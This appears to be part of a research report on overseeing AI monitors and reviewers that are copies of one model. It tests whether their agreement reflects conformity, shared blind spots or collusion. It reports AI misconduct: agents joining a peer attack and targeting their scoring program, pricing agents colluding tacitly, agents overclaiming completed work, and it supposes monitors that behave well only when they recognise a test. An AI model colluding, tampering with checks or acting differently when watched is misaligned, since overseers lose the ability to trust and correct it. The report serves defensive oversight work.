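METR couldn't compare agents that had seen their peers join the Hugging Face attack with similar agents that hadn't, but an overseer who plans ahead can set up that comparison. Suppose three copies of a model review a program, discuss it and all approve it. The program may be sound. If it isn't, the copies may share an error, some may have gone along with the others, or they may be colluding. The table lists five tests, roughly from least to most work.

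| Test | Possible result | Evidence against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect answers before any exchange | All the copies already approve | Conformity to answers they have read | Sound program, shared error, collusion without messages |
| Ask for a second answer without peer input | Copies drop their objections just as often as after discussion | Peer influence as the main cause | Random variation, shared error, collusion |
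| Substitute a different model | The new model finds a real flaw | A sound program | Shared error, conformity, collusion |
| Reward objections that hold up | Copies now report real flaws | A complete blind spot for those flaws | Conformity, reluctance to object, collusion |
| Plant known faults | Copies working alone find them | A blind spot for faults of that kind | Any explanation for faults of other kinds |

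### Answers with and without peers

If all three copies approved the program before they saw each other's answers, none approved because of what a peer wrote. They may still share an error. Hao and colleagues collected isolated answers from five copies of GPT-4o, and all five agreed on 3,852 of 4,900 questions. The researchers note that the copies answered "independently" only in that they did not communicate. An isolated copy could also still approve because it expects its peers to, and isolated copies could collude by predicting each other's choices.

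An overseer who forgot to save the first answers can ask new copies the same question, but their answers may differ by chance. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each of 198 science questions three times in isolation, two answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time. Repeating the question shows how large this variation is but does not remove errors the copies share.

If the copies disagreed at first and agreed after discussion, the overseer needs to know whether they would have changed their answers without it. To find out, the overseer can have copies revise the same first answers both after discussion and alone, asking for the revision in the same words each time. If copies drop 30 of 100 objections after discussion and 20 of 100 alone, peer influence accounts for a net 10 of the dropped objections.

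This comparison gives a rate over many cases, but it can't show why a copy changed its answer in any one case. The overseer also has to run it on the model in use, because the rate varies between models. In Hao and colleagues' tests on questions that had divided the copies, the share of answers that changed in private ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. Colluding copies could approve the program both in private and with the other copies, so the test is no evidence against collusion.

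### A different model

If a different model reports a flaw in a program that the copies approved, and a person or an automatic test confirms it, the overseer knows that the copies were wrong. The overseer can then ask a fresh copy of the original model directly about that part of the program. If the copy recognises the flaw, the model had the knowledge to see it.

If the new model finds nothing, the overseer learns much less, because the model may just be a poor reviewer. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. They asked several models for a referee report, using the same one-sentence prompt. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

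Models can also miss the same things. In the main test by Kohli, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so replacing one judge with another from that panel would not have produced the right answer on any of those items.

An overseer should also try different instructions before concluding that a model has a blind spot. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code on the astrophysics papers with the same model and tools but two prompts. With a one-sentence prompt, it only read each paper before replying, and it found 28.8% of the errors. With detailed instructions, it also wrote and ran scripts to check the numbers, and found 61.0%. Three copies given the short prompt could all have judged a paper sound just because none of them had checked the calculations.

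Substitution can also test whether a judge is lenient towards models from its own family. Zubeldia and colleagues had judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide whether each review had found a planted error, then compared the judge from the reviewer's family with the other two. On average, the same-family judge credited the reviewer with finding slightly fewer errors, by 1.4 percentage points in astrophysics and 0.2 in machine learning. This is good evidence against family favouritism on this task, although the researchers note that the test could not detect a bias shared by all three judges.

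### Rewards for objecting

If copies report more real flaws when given an incentive to object, they may have been able to see those flaws all along. A developer can train them with a reward for objections or tell them that their score depends on finding flaws. Training is the stronger incentive, but it may teach copies to find flaws they could not find before. Telling them avoids that problem, but they may ignore what they are told.

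The test has to include sound programs as well as flawed ones. Suppose copies object to 40 of 100 flawed programs and 5 of 100 sound ones. If a reward raises these numbers to 70 and 8, the copies are finding flaws they used to miss or keep to themselves. If it raises them to 60 and 25, objections have risen by 20 in both groups, and the copies may just be objecting more often, whether or not a program is flawed. In the 2026 debate-training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the critic came to object to nearly every solution, so a developer should reward only objections that a separate check confirms.

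If the reward makes no difference, the copies may have a blind spot, or they may be colluding for something they value more than the reward. Colluding copies could also collect the reward by reporting minor flaws without reporting the one that matters to them.

### Planted faults

An overseer who plants a fault in a program knows what reviewers should find, and can test copies on the same fault under different conditions. If copies find the fault when working alone but approve the program after reading that their peers approved it, conformity is the likely cause. If they report the fault in a stranger's work but pass it when they believe another copy wrote it, they may be favouring or colluding with that copy. If no copy ever finds the fault, a blind spot is the simplest explanation.

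An overseer can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). If a tester finds 16 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate is 80%. If the tester also finds 24 real faults, there were probably about $24/0.8 = 30$ in total, so about six remain.

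The estimate is wrong if planted faults are easier to find than real ones, and other researchers have argued that they are much easier. If the tester in this example finds only 40% of real faults, the program had 60 real faults, and 36 are left.

Testers can also misjudge which faults are hard to find. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors that they classed as subtle, clear or blatant. Among general errors in the machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers found 71% of the subtle ones but only 45% of the clear ones. The subtle errors included typos and repeated words, which are easy to spot, while the clear ones included contradictions between a paper's methods and its results. The researchers acknowledge that their planted errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally.

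AI models wrote the planted errors in that experiment. This is convenient but risky for testing copies, because a model asked to invent flaws for a copy of itself can most easily invent ones it recognises as flaws, and is least likely to think of those in its blind spots. An overseer can get better test material from faults that people later discovered in the model's own work, as in the tests of self-monitoring that used a model's own actions.

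### Capture–recapture estimates

Another method needs no planted faults. It uses the overlap between two reviewers' lists to estimate how many real faults are left. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count the marked animals in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, the population is probably small. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, say the method was introduced to software inspection in 1992, the year Eick, Loader and colleagues published *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding*.

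Let $N$ be the unknown number of faults. One reviewer finds $n_1$ of them, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ faults are on both lists. If the reviewers find each fault with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then $n_1 \approx pN$ and $n_2 \approx qN$. If they also work independently, $m \approx pqN$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the estimate

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

The mathematician George Pólya suggested the same formula for proofreaders in 1975, as Klazar (2025) recounts in *Cardinalities in proofreading*. If two reviewers each find 20 faults and 16 are the same, the estimated total is $20 \times 20/16 = 25$. Together they found 24 different faults, so only one seems to be left.

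Now suppose that the reviewers are copies and the program has 100 faults. Each copy has an 80% chance of finding each of 25 faults, but both miss the other 75 because they share a blind spot. On average, each copy finds $0.8 \times 25 = 20$ faults, and $0.8^2 \times 25 = 16$ are on both lists. The estimated total is again 25, although the copies have missed 76 faults.

The same calculation works for less extreme cases. Suppose the chance that a copy finds a fault varies from fault to fault, with average $\bar p$ and variance $v$, and that the two copies' random draws are independent. Each copy then finds about $N\bar p$ faults, and the overlap is about $N(\bar p^2 + v)$, so

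$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1 + v/\bar p^2}.$$

In the example, $\bar p = 0.2$ and $v = 0.12$, so the estimate is a quarter of the true number. Differences in difficulty between faults always push the estimate down. An estimate well above the number of faults found is therefore a useful warning that faults were missed, but a low estimate from two copies doesn't show that few were missed.

Discussion between copies makes the problem worse. If each copy in the example adds the faults the other found to its own list, both lists contain the same 24 faults. The estimate becomes $24 \times 24/24 = 24$, which suggests that no faults remain to be found. So the overseer has to use the lists the copies made before they exchanged anything.

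Human inspectors have a milder form of the same problem. Vander Wiel and Votta pointed out in *Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods* (1993) that the method's wildlife assumptions do not match design reviews. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam found in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that this mismatch leads people to underestimate how many faults remain. Briand and colleagues tested several estimators on inspections by NASA professionals of requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors.

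One correction is the "jackknife" estimator, which Briand and colleagues recommend because it allows for some faults being harder to find than others. With two reviewers, its simplest version takes the total number of faults found and adds half the number that only one reviewer found, which gives $24 + 8/2 = 28$ in the example. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) proposes a method that uses the correlations between inspectors. In a numerical analysis, this method outperformed methods that assume independence.

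Neither correction can account for the faults in the blind spot. The two copies would turn in the same lists for a program with only the 25 visible faults as for the program with 100, so no formula that uses only those lists can distinguish the two programs. Adding more copies doesn't help.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer may be able to find out from it why copies agree. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote that it should continue because its peers were doing it, which is fairly direct evidence of conformity. Written reasoning is much less useful for detecting shared error, because a copy that wrongly judges a program to be safe will sincerely explain why it is safe.

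Collusion is the hardest case. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what AI pricing agents wrote with what they did. In a simulated market, agents set prices for two or three firms over 300 rounds. They saw each other's previous prices but could not exchange messages. All the firms in a market used the same model, and the researchers tested nine models. With two firms, the competitive price was about 1.47. At that price, neither firm could gain by changing its price alone. Joint profits were highest at about 1.92.

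They scored each market by its average profit $\bar\pi$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^{\text{competitive}}}{\pi^{\text{joint}} - \pi^{\text{competitive}}}$$

A score of 0 means the firms earn competitive profits, and a score of 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly would. With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56. These scores may be too high, because the profit benchmarks in the paper's appendix do not match its stated rule for customer demand. If the simulation followed that rule, the scores should be about 0.8 and 0.3, still above the competitive level. With three firms, the reported scores fell to 0.36 and 0.27 and varied widely between runs.

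Lee and Park then measured whether the written reasoning was faithful. They extracted the causes each agent said affected its market, such as its rival's price, and checked them against statistical patterns in the actual prices and profits. In markets with two firms, GPT-5 had the highest faithfulness score of the nine models (0.94 out of 1), even though its prices were too high. Sonnet scored only 0.68, but its stated attitude to competing or cooperating closely matched its pricing. Across the models, collusion had no clear relationship with faithful reasoning.

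The paper's subtitle overstates the case when it says that monitoring written reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Lee and Park say that a regulator could have identified the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning alone. Their results do show that a high faithfulness score is no evidence of innocence. An agent can accurately describe a plan that its overseer would reject, so someone has to read the plan. The measure of attitude is also rough, because it classes a firm that matches its rival's last price as neutral, even when both prices are near the monopoly level.

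In AI oversight, as in markets, accurate reasoning probably doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. A monitor could correctly explain which features of a command led it to approve the command, even if the approval was part of a scheme. Outcomes need to be checked in both settings. A market price can be compared with a calculated competitive price, but there is no such benchmark for a reviewer's approval unless the overseer already knows whether the work is sound.

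The rate of collusion among the pricing agents can't be applied to monitors, because the agents were instructed to maximise profit, met the same rivals for 300 rounds, and had not been told that high prices were forbidden. They therefore had little reason to hide a cooperative strategy, whereas a monitor that colludes against its overseer has a reason to write misleading reasoning. Models also leave relevant information out of their written reasoning when they have no such reason. Lee and Park cite an earlier experiment in which reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used less than 20% of the time. A forbidden plan in the written reasoning is thus strong evidence of collusion, but its absence is only weak evidence against it.

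### Copies that recognise a test

All these tests depend on copies behaving the same way in the test as they do at work. Honest copies with a blind spot have no reason to behave differently, so the main difficulty in testing them is finding realistic faults. Colluding copies do have a reason, and Lee and Park raise this problem for a test that presents pricing agents with hypothetical moves by a rival, since the agents may adapt their reasoning once they detect the test.

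Suppose a monitor would let through half of another copy's sabotage in real use, but reports all of it whenever it suspects a test. If it recognises 98% of the planted cases as tests, it misses only $0.02 \times 50\% = 1\%$ of them. More planted cases of the same kind would measure that 1% more precisely, but would not bring it closer to the 50% missed in real use.

The overseer can make tests harder to recognise by planting faults in ordinary work and removing them before anyone uses it. But the overseer can't easily check whether this worked, because a colluding monitor that recognised every planted fault would produce the same test results as an honest, capable one.

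## Which oversight designs withstand agreement among copies?

The right safeguard depends on why the copies agree. An overseer can reduce conformity by controlling what the copies read and by saving their first answers. Catching a shared error requires a check that doesn't make the same error, such as a different model, a person, a test or a measurement. All of these safeguards have drawbacks, and some interfere with each other.

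### Keeping first answers and objections

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents were asked what a person having fun feels. Two answered "pleasure" and one answered "laughter". After reading each other's answers, all three switched, so the majority changed to "laughter" although the exchange had added no new information. An overseer who saw only the final vote would count two votes for "laughter" and not know that every agent had changed its answer.

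The simplest precaution is to have each copy submit its first answer before reading any others, and to store those answers where no copy can change them. This takes almost no extra work, because the copies have to write those answers anyway. It is harder to decide what to do when discussion changes the verdict. Li and colleagues found that always keeping the first majority prevents collapses but loses many corrections. A person could instead review only the verdicts that changed. In Li and colleagues' GLM-4.6 panels, that would have meant reviewing 11 of 200 questions. Judging all 11 correctly would have undone the six collapses and kept the five corrections, raising accuracy from 75.5% to 78.5%.

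The overseer should also keep a record of objections that a copy later withdraws. If a copy objected that a program crashes on an empty list, someone can run the program on an empty list. The overseer can set aside an objection that the copy withdrew after such a test, but should review one that it withdrew even though nobody had answered it.

Sending every objection to a person can require many human reviews, though. Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each finds a flaw in 70% of flawed programs and wrongly reports one in 30% of sound programs. If one objection triggers a human review, people will review 99.8% of flawed programs but also 83% of sound ones. Requiring two objections lowers these figures to 97% and 47%. Rewarding copies for winning arguments leads to more unnecessary reviews, because a critic trained that way objects to nearly everything.

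An overseer can also limit what copies tell each other. Hao and colleagues found that the number of peers behind an answer influenced copies more than whether the answer was right, which is a reason to pass on findings without verdicts or vote counts. For example, an overseer could pass on "Line 40 divides by zero when the list is empty," which another copy can check, but leave out "Four reviewers approve," which only gives it a reason to conform. Reducing the number of peers may not be enough, since discussion among Bertalanič and Fortuna's copies still did worse than private revision when each copy saw only two others.

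Asking copies to care about the truth doesn't seem to work. Wynn and colleagues told agents to maximise a payoff they would receive for each right answer. The agents gave up right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The payoff existed only in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about what training with a real reward would do.

### Adding an outsider to the monitors

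None of these measures helps if every copy starts with the same wrong answer. In the earlier example, three copies each missed 20% of an agent's bad actions, and 15% of bad actions lay in a blind spot they shared. Suppose the developer replaces one copy with a weaker monitor, built on an unrelated model, that misses 40% of bad actions independently of the copies.

If any alarm triggers a review, a bad action gets through only when both copies and the outsider miss it. With $q \approx 5.9\%$ as each copy's miss rate outside the blind spot, the chance is

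$$(0.15 + 0.85\,q^2) \times 0.4 \approx 6.1\%,$$

compared with 15.0% for three copies. The outsider is a worse monitor than the copy it replaced, but it catches 60% of the actions that no copy would ever flag.

If a review requires two alarms, the same replacement does harm. Inside the blind spot both copies stay silent, so they outvote the outsider every time. Elsewhere the outsider is simply a less reliable voter than the copy was. The share of bad actions that get through is

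$$0.15 + 0.85\,\big[q^2 + 2q(1-q) \times 0.4\big] \approx 19.1\%,$$

up from 15.8%.

| Monitors | Missed if one alarm is enough | Missed if two alarms are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Two copies and one outsider | 6.1% | 19.1% |
| One copy and two outsiders unrelated to each other | 3.2% | 25.6% |

A developer who pays for different monitors and then takes a majority vote can therefore end up worse off than with copies.

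It is optimistic to assume that the outsider errs independently, since models from different developers share many mistakes. If the outsider still missed 40% of bad actions overall but 70% of those in the copies' blind spot, 10.6% of bad actions would get past all three monitors under the one-alarm rule. The gain would be smaller than with independent errors, but still considerable.

The one-alarm rule also produces more false alarms. In a hypothetical example, an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, ten of them bad. The copies all wrongly flag the same 1% of harmless actions, and the outsider wrongly flags 5%, independently of the copies. Three copies would catch 8.5 bad actions a day and raise about 100 false alarms. Adding the outsider would increase those figures to 9.4 and about 594, so each additional bad action caught would require around 550 more reviews.

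Those reviews could cancel the benefit. If reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged bad actions when the queue is short, but fewer than about 81% when it is six times as long, the developer stops fewer bad actions with the outsider than without it. A drop of that size is plausible, given how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study missed. The developer could avoid this problem by not having a person review every alarm, as in Claude Code's auto mode. It could also run an automatic test first on alarms that only the outsider raised.

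### Do mixed panels do better?

The widely repeated claim that two different agents can match sixteen identical ones comes from *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026). The study tested panels of 2 to 16 agents on seven sets of questions, using three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The table gives the results for panels that voted without discussion.

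| Panel | Agents needed to match 16 copies | Best accuracy at any panel size |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16 | 65.5% |
| Copies with different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Different models with different personas | 2 | 76.9% |

The comparison gives mixed panels an advantage. The figure for copies is an average over three panels, one for each model, whereas a mixed panel can benefit from its best member on every question. If three models scored 80%, 65% and 50% alone, a mixture scoring 72% would beat their average of 65%, but a developer would do better using the best model alone. The headline comparison omits a panel of sixteen copies of the best model.

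Zhang and colleagues, in a paper later titled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five ways of running a panel on nine sets of questions with four models. None of the five clearly beat a single model that reasoned step by step in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The researchers then mixed two models in four of the methods, including the panel discussion that Du and colleagues introduced, by choosing one model at random each time an agent had to write something.

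| Panel method | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama-3.1-70B only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' discussion | 74.3% | 69.9% | 76.7% |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| ChatEval | 74.8% | 69.6% | 75.1% |
| AgentVerse | 75.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |

In three of the four rows, the mixture beat the better of the two single-model panels, so replacing some copies with a weaker model can improve a panel. But a single GPT-4o-mini that reasoned step by step averaged 77.0% on the same nine sets, slightly more than the best mixture and with far less computation. The mixtures gained mainly on questions that one of the two models could answer alone, and they usually failed when both models had failed alone.

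A weak member can also lower a panel's accuracy. Wynn and colleagues compared a vote on first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. On MMLU, an exam-style test, discussion lowered the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistrals from 40.0% to 28.0%. A group with one of each model improved from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Across three tests, discussion lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons for mixed groups and in 6 of 9 for groups of copies, though many of the changes were small enough to be chance. Mixing models did not protect these groups from conformity.

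These experiments measured majority answers on exams, where a weak model's wrong votes count as much as a strong model's right ones. A weak model that only raises alarms doesn't outvote stronger models, and its drawback is false alarms. The evidence is therefore stronger for adding a different model as a separate source of alarms than for adding one to a discussion.

### Personas and prompts as cheap diversity

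Giving copies different personas costs much less than running a second model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, it raised the best accuracy of copies by half a point. It did make the answers look more varied. The researchers converted each answer, including its reasoning, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the answers were to each other. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1, they computed

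$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}.$$

This is 1 if all $n$ answers are identical and $n$ if they have nothing in common. For two answers with a similarity of 0.9, it is 1.22.

On ARC, a set of science questions, personas raised $K^*$ from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy by only 0.2 points. Using different models raised $K^*$ to 1.25 and accuracy by 2.5 points. So an overseer can't tell from the variety of the copies' arguments whether their errors are less alike. Personas helped more when the models already differed, raising the best accuracy from 71.5% to 76.9%. The experiment doesn't show why.

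Personas can also make a reviewer worse. *SLMJury* (2026) gave small AI judges six personas. The best judges' scores hardly changed, and Qwen3-14B's had a range of only 0.08%. A lenient persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 10.2% because the model started to accept wrong solutions with plausible reasoning, and a strict one lowered Phi-4-mini's by 11.9% because it started to reject correct solutions. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference, but that irrelevant details such as a name or a colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) used personas to imitate groups of human annotators, and found that persona prompting was the least consistent of the prompting methods and often the least accurate.

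Other inexpensive changes have similar limits. According to *SynthAVE*, a new prompt adds little to a panel compared with a model from a new family. Retraining the same model with different random choices isn't enough either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two Qwen judges that differed only in this way made errors that correlated at 0.36–0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models. The paper's ten judges were more varied than a set of copies, but were still equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

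The most direct way to try to make copies disagree is to give some of them a contrary persona. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight personas, ranging from a troublemaker, who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a peacemaker, who puts harmony first. They tested every combination in two-member discussions of common-sense questions. For two copies of Qwen3-32B, accuracy ranged from 81.98%, with two peacemakers, to 83.87%. The best of the 45 combinations was therefore only 0.25 percentage points more accurate than a pair with no personas, which scored 83.62%. A single copy of Qwen scored 85.50%, more than any of the pairs.

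Yao and colleagues recommend mixing the two personas, but they have little evidence for this. The personas mattered more when Qwen discussed the questions with Llama-3.3-70B, with scores ranging from 78.95% to 82.06%, and the best pair was two troublemakers. Adding a judge made a bigger difference than any persona. The Qwen pair scored 86.65% when another copy of Qwen chose between the two answers.

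A prompt can still be valuable when it gives a copy different work to do, like the instructions that led Zubeldia and colleagues' reviewers to check the numbers with scripts. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), which describes a method for finding security flaws with AI agents, reports two cases of unanimous error:

- Three agents read the same specification and made the same mistake about the order of bytes. A more senior agent that had not seen their conversation noticed it.
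- All the agents dismissed a real flaw in an image-colour library, because triggering it seemed to need a file of 174 MB. An agent with the task of searching for other triggers found one of 4.8 KB.

Two anecdotes can't establish how often this works, and in the first the rescuer may have been a stronger model. But in the second, the new role sent an agent to look where nobody had looked. Neither a persona such as "careful logician" nor a bare instruction to disagree does that. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested a devil's-advocate instruction on medical questions, and it overturned none of 746 verdicts on which the agents had agreed.

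### Resolving a disagreement instead of judging it

If two models disagree, an overseer can ask them to work out which answer is right instead of having each defend a side. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this disagreement resolution. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and they continue until they agree or reach five turns. A weaker model acting as judge reads the transcript and gives the final answer.

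They tested it with two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on 620 expert-level questions. On each question, the two models in a pair had initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| How the answer came about | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Adversarial debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments, read by the judge | 57.0% |
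| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better model of each pair, alone | 64.6% |

With debate, the judge did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random. Resolution did clearly better, but on average not as well as taking the better model's answer. For the pair of GLM and Kimi, resolution beat the better model by 67.6% to 64.9%, but for GPT-4o and Claude it did worse than showing the judge two independent arguments. With stronger judges, debate came out slightly ahead.

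In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the judge contributed almost nothing. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases on every set of questions, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. But more than a third of the disputes ended in agreement on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The researchers also assume that the models are honest.

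The method has a more basic limitation for copies, because it can start only when they disagree, and two copies with the same blind spot won't disagree about what they both miss. The crux, the exact step on which the models differ, may be the most useful part for an overseer. If the models write it down before either gives in, a person or a test can check that step without trusting the agreement that follows.

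### Checks that don't rest on a model's judgment

Running a program can show whether it produces the right output, regardless of how many copies approve of it. AgentVerse was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison that ran the programs it wrote. With GPT-4o-mini, it solved 85.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, while the same model reasoning alone solved 78.1% and no other panel got above 74%. But running the code doesn't guarantee better results. On a second set of programming tasks, AgentVerse solved 58.9% and the single model 62.3%.

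How well tests catch errors depends largely on who writes them. In Elasky and colleagues' example, a program accepted impossible sums because its author had the wrong minimum. If the same copy had written the tests, it would probably have repeated the mistake, and the program would have passed. Better tests come from the people who set the requirements, from past failures, or from measuring the result, such as restoring a backup to see whether it works. Formal proofs have a similar weakness. Software can verify that a program meets its specification without relying on anyone's opinion, but somebody has to write the specification and may leave out something important.

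External evidence can also break a false consensus. *Unanimously Wrong* retrieved documents with evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the question again with those documents included. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong answers changed, but only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones did. Irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong answers. The effect came mostly from the documents' content, because a neutral instruction separated right from wrong answers nearly as well. Most of the wrong answers still didn't change. The method also depends on the model changing its answers neither too rarely nor too readily, since Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2% of its wrong unanimous answers but also up to 28.3% of its right ones.

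Tests and measurements hinder collusion as well as shared error, because persuasion can't change their results. This holds only if the copies can't tamper with them. Tampering is a real concern after the Hugging Face attack, in which agents targeted the program that scored their tasks.

### Why people should audit unanimous verdicts

For the many questions that have no test, people have to check some of the work themselves. They usually make different mistakes from models. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether AI judges notice when a reply makes poor use of what it knows about the user. Of the 36 replies that took too little account of this information, two human annotators both recognised 94.4%, and the best AI judge recognised 63.9%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 errors that a decision model, a cheaper kind of AI judge, had made with confidence. Three language-model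 judges repeated these errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 predicted by the paper's baseline. Twelve of the errors concerned medical answers on which the physicians who labelled them had been unanimous.

Many systems direct human reviewers to disputed cases. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for analysing long agent runs and acknowledges that agreement can reflect shared errors. But the tool's optional second review covers only the stages where the judge's confidence or the agreement between votes fell below 0.6, and the same judge model does this review by default.

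In Kohli's test of nine different judges, the percentages imply about 251 wrong verdicts among the 681 items on which the judges disagreed and 29 among the 319 on which they were unanimous. A person would therefore find about four times as many errors in an hour by checking the disputed items. But checking only those items would miss the 29 errors in the unanimous ones.

Copies of one model agree so often that their unanimous verdicts can contain more errors than their disputed ones. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each, and all eight verdicts agreed on 705 of them. Somebody who reviewed only disputes would see 69 runs. In 43 of those, the dispute was over whether an agent had falsely claimed to have finished a review or had just failed to mention a gap. If 5% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, there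 would be 35 errors among them, compared with 23 in the disputed runs even if a third of those verdicts were wrong.

Only an audit can show how reliable unanimous answers are on a particular kind of work. *Unanimously Wrong* used eight answers to each question. On three sets of medical questions, 13.4%, 17.7% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a fourth set, written to be difficult for experts, 79.0% were wrong. An overseer who had audited only the first three sets would not have known that the error rate was so much higher on the fourth.

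A small random sample is enough to find a common problem. If 9.1% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's test, a sample of 30 has a 94% chance of containing at least one error. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, people would have to check about 30,000 verdicts without finding an error, which is rarely practical. It therefore makes sense to check every unanimous approval of an irreversible action and a small share of the rest.

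The overseer can improve the sample by including more suspicious cases. Suppose that 134 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and that counter-evidence changes 20% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones, in line with the figures in *Unanimously Wrong*. A person who checked the 62 answers that changed would find about 27 errors, or 44%, compared with 13% in a random sample. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes finding such cases with a risk score, which it reports separated wrong verdicts from right ones better than other measures when at least 80% of the judges agreed. Neither method replaces the random part of the sample, because 107 of the 134 wrong answers in this example would not have changed.

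Auditors can also conform to the copies' verdicts, so they should judge each case before they learn what the copies decided. The overseer should include a few known errors among the cases to find out how many the auditors catch. Otherwise, an audit that finds no errors could mean either that the verdicts were sound or that the auditors were careless.

### Collusion and conflicts between safeguards

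Random audits also make collusion riskier, and unlike planted faults, they give the copies no test to recognise, because a person selects real verdicts after the copies have given them. Suppose auditors check 2% of unanimous approvals and recognise 80% of the bad ones. If two colluding copies let 50 bad actions through, auditors have a 55% chance of catching at least one. If the copies let only one through, the chance is 1.6%, so sampling offers little protection against a single decisive act of sabotage.

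| Safeguard | Effect on collusion | Main conflict or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first answers | Small, since copies can predict each other's silence | Using them as the verdict loses corrections |
| Exchange of findings only | Narrows the channel between copies | Harder to explain a subtle flaw |
| Unrelated model | Probably makes it harder, because the monitors are less alike | More false alarms; a majority vote can cancel the benefit |
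| Fresh context | Removes the shared conversation | The reviewer may lack facts that matter |
| Reward for winning | Weak if copies value their plan more | Objections become so common that they mean little |
| Tests and measurements | Strong, if copies can't alter them | They cover only what somebody thought to check |
| Random human audits | Strong against repeated sabotage, weak against a single act | People's time and attention |

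Collecting independent reports and test results before discussion avoids some of these conflicts. An unrelated model that joins the discussion from the start may adopt the copies' answer before giving its own. If it reports first and the software treats its alarm as sufficient, later discussion can add corrections without erasing the alarm. Tests should also come before discussion, so that the copies argue about results instead of guessing them.

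Using unrelated models is harder in adversarial debate. Irving and colleagues wanted the debaters to be copies so that neither could overpower the other. Replacing one copy with a weaker, unrelated model might add knowledge that the remaining copy lacks, but the weaker debater could lose even when it is right. A developer can instead keep the debaters equal and use the unrelated model as the judge or as a separate monitor. However, the model most likely to see a flaw in the copies' shared reasoning then does not question them.
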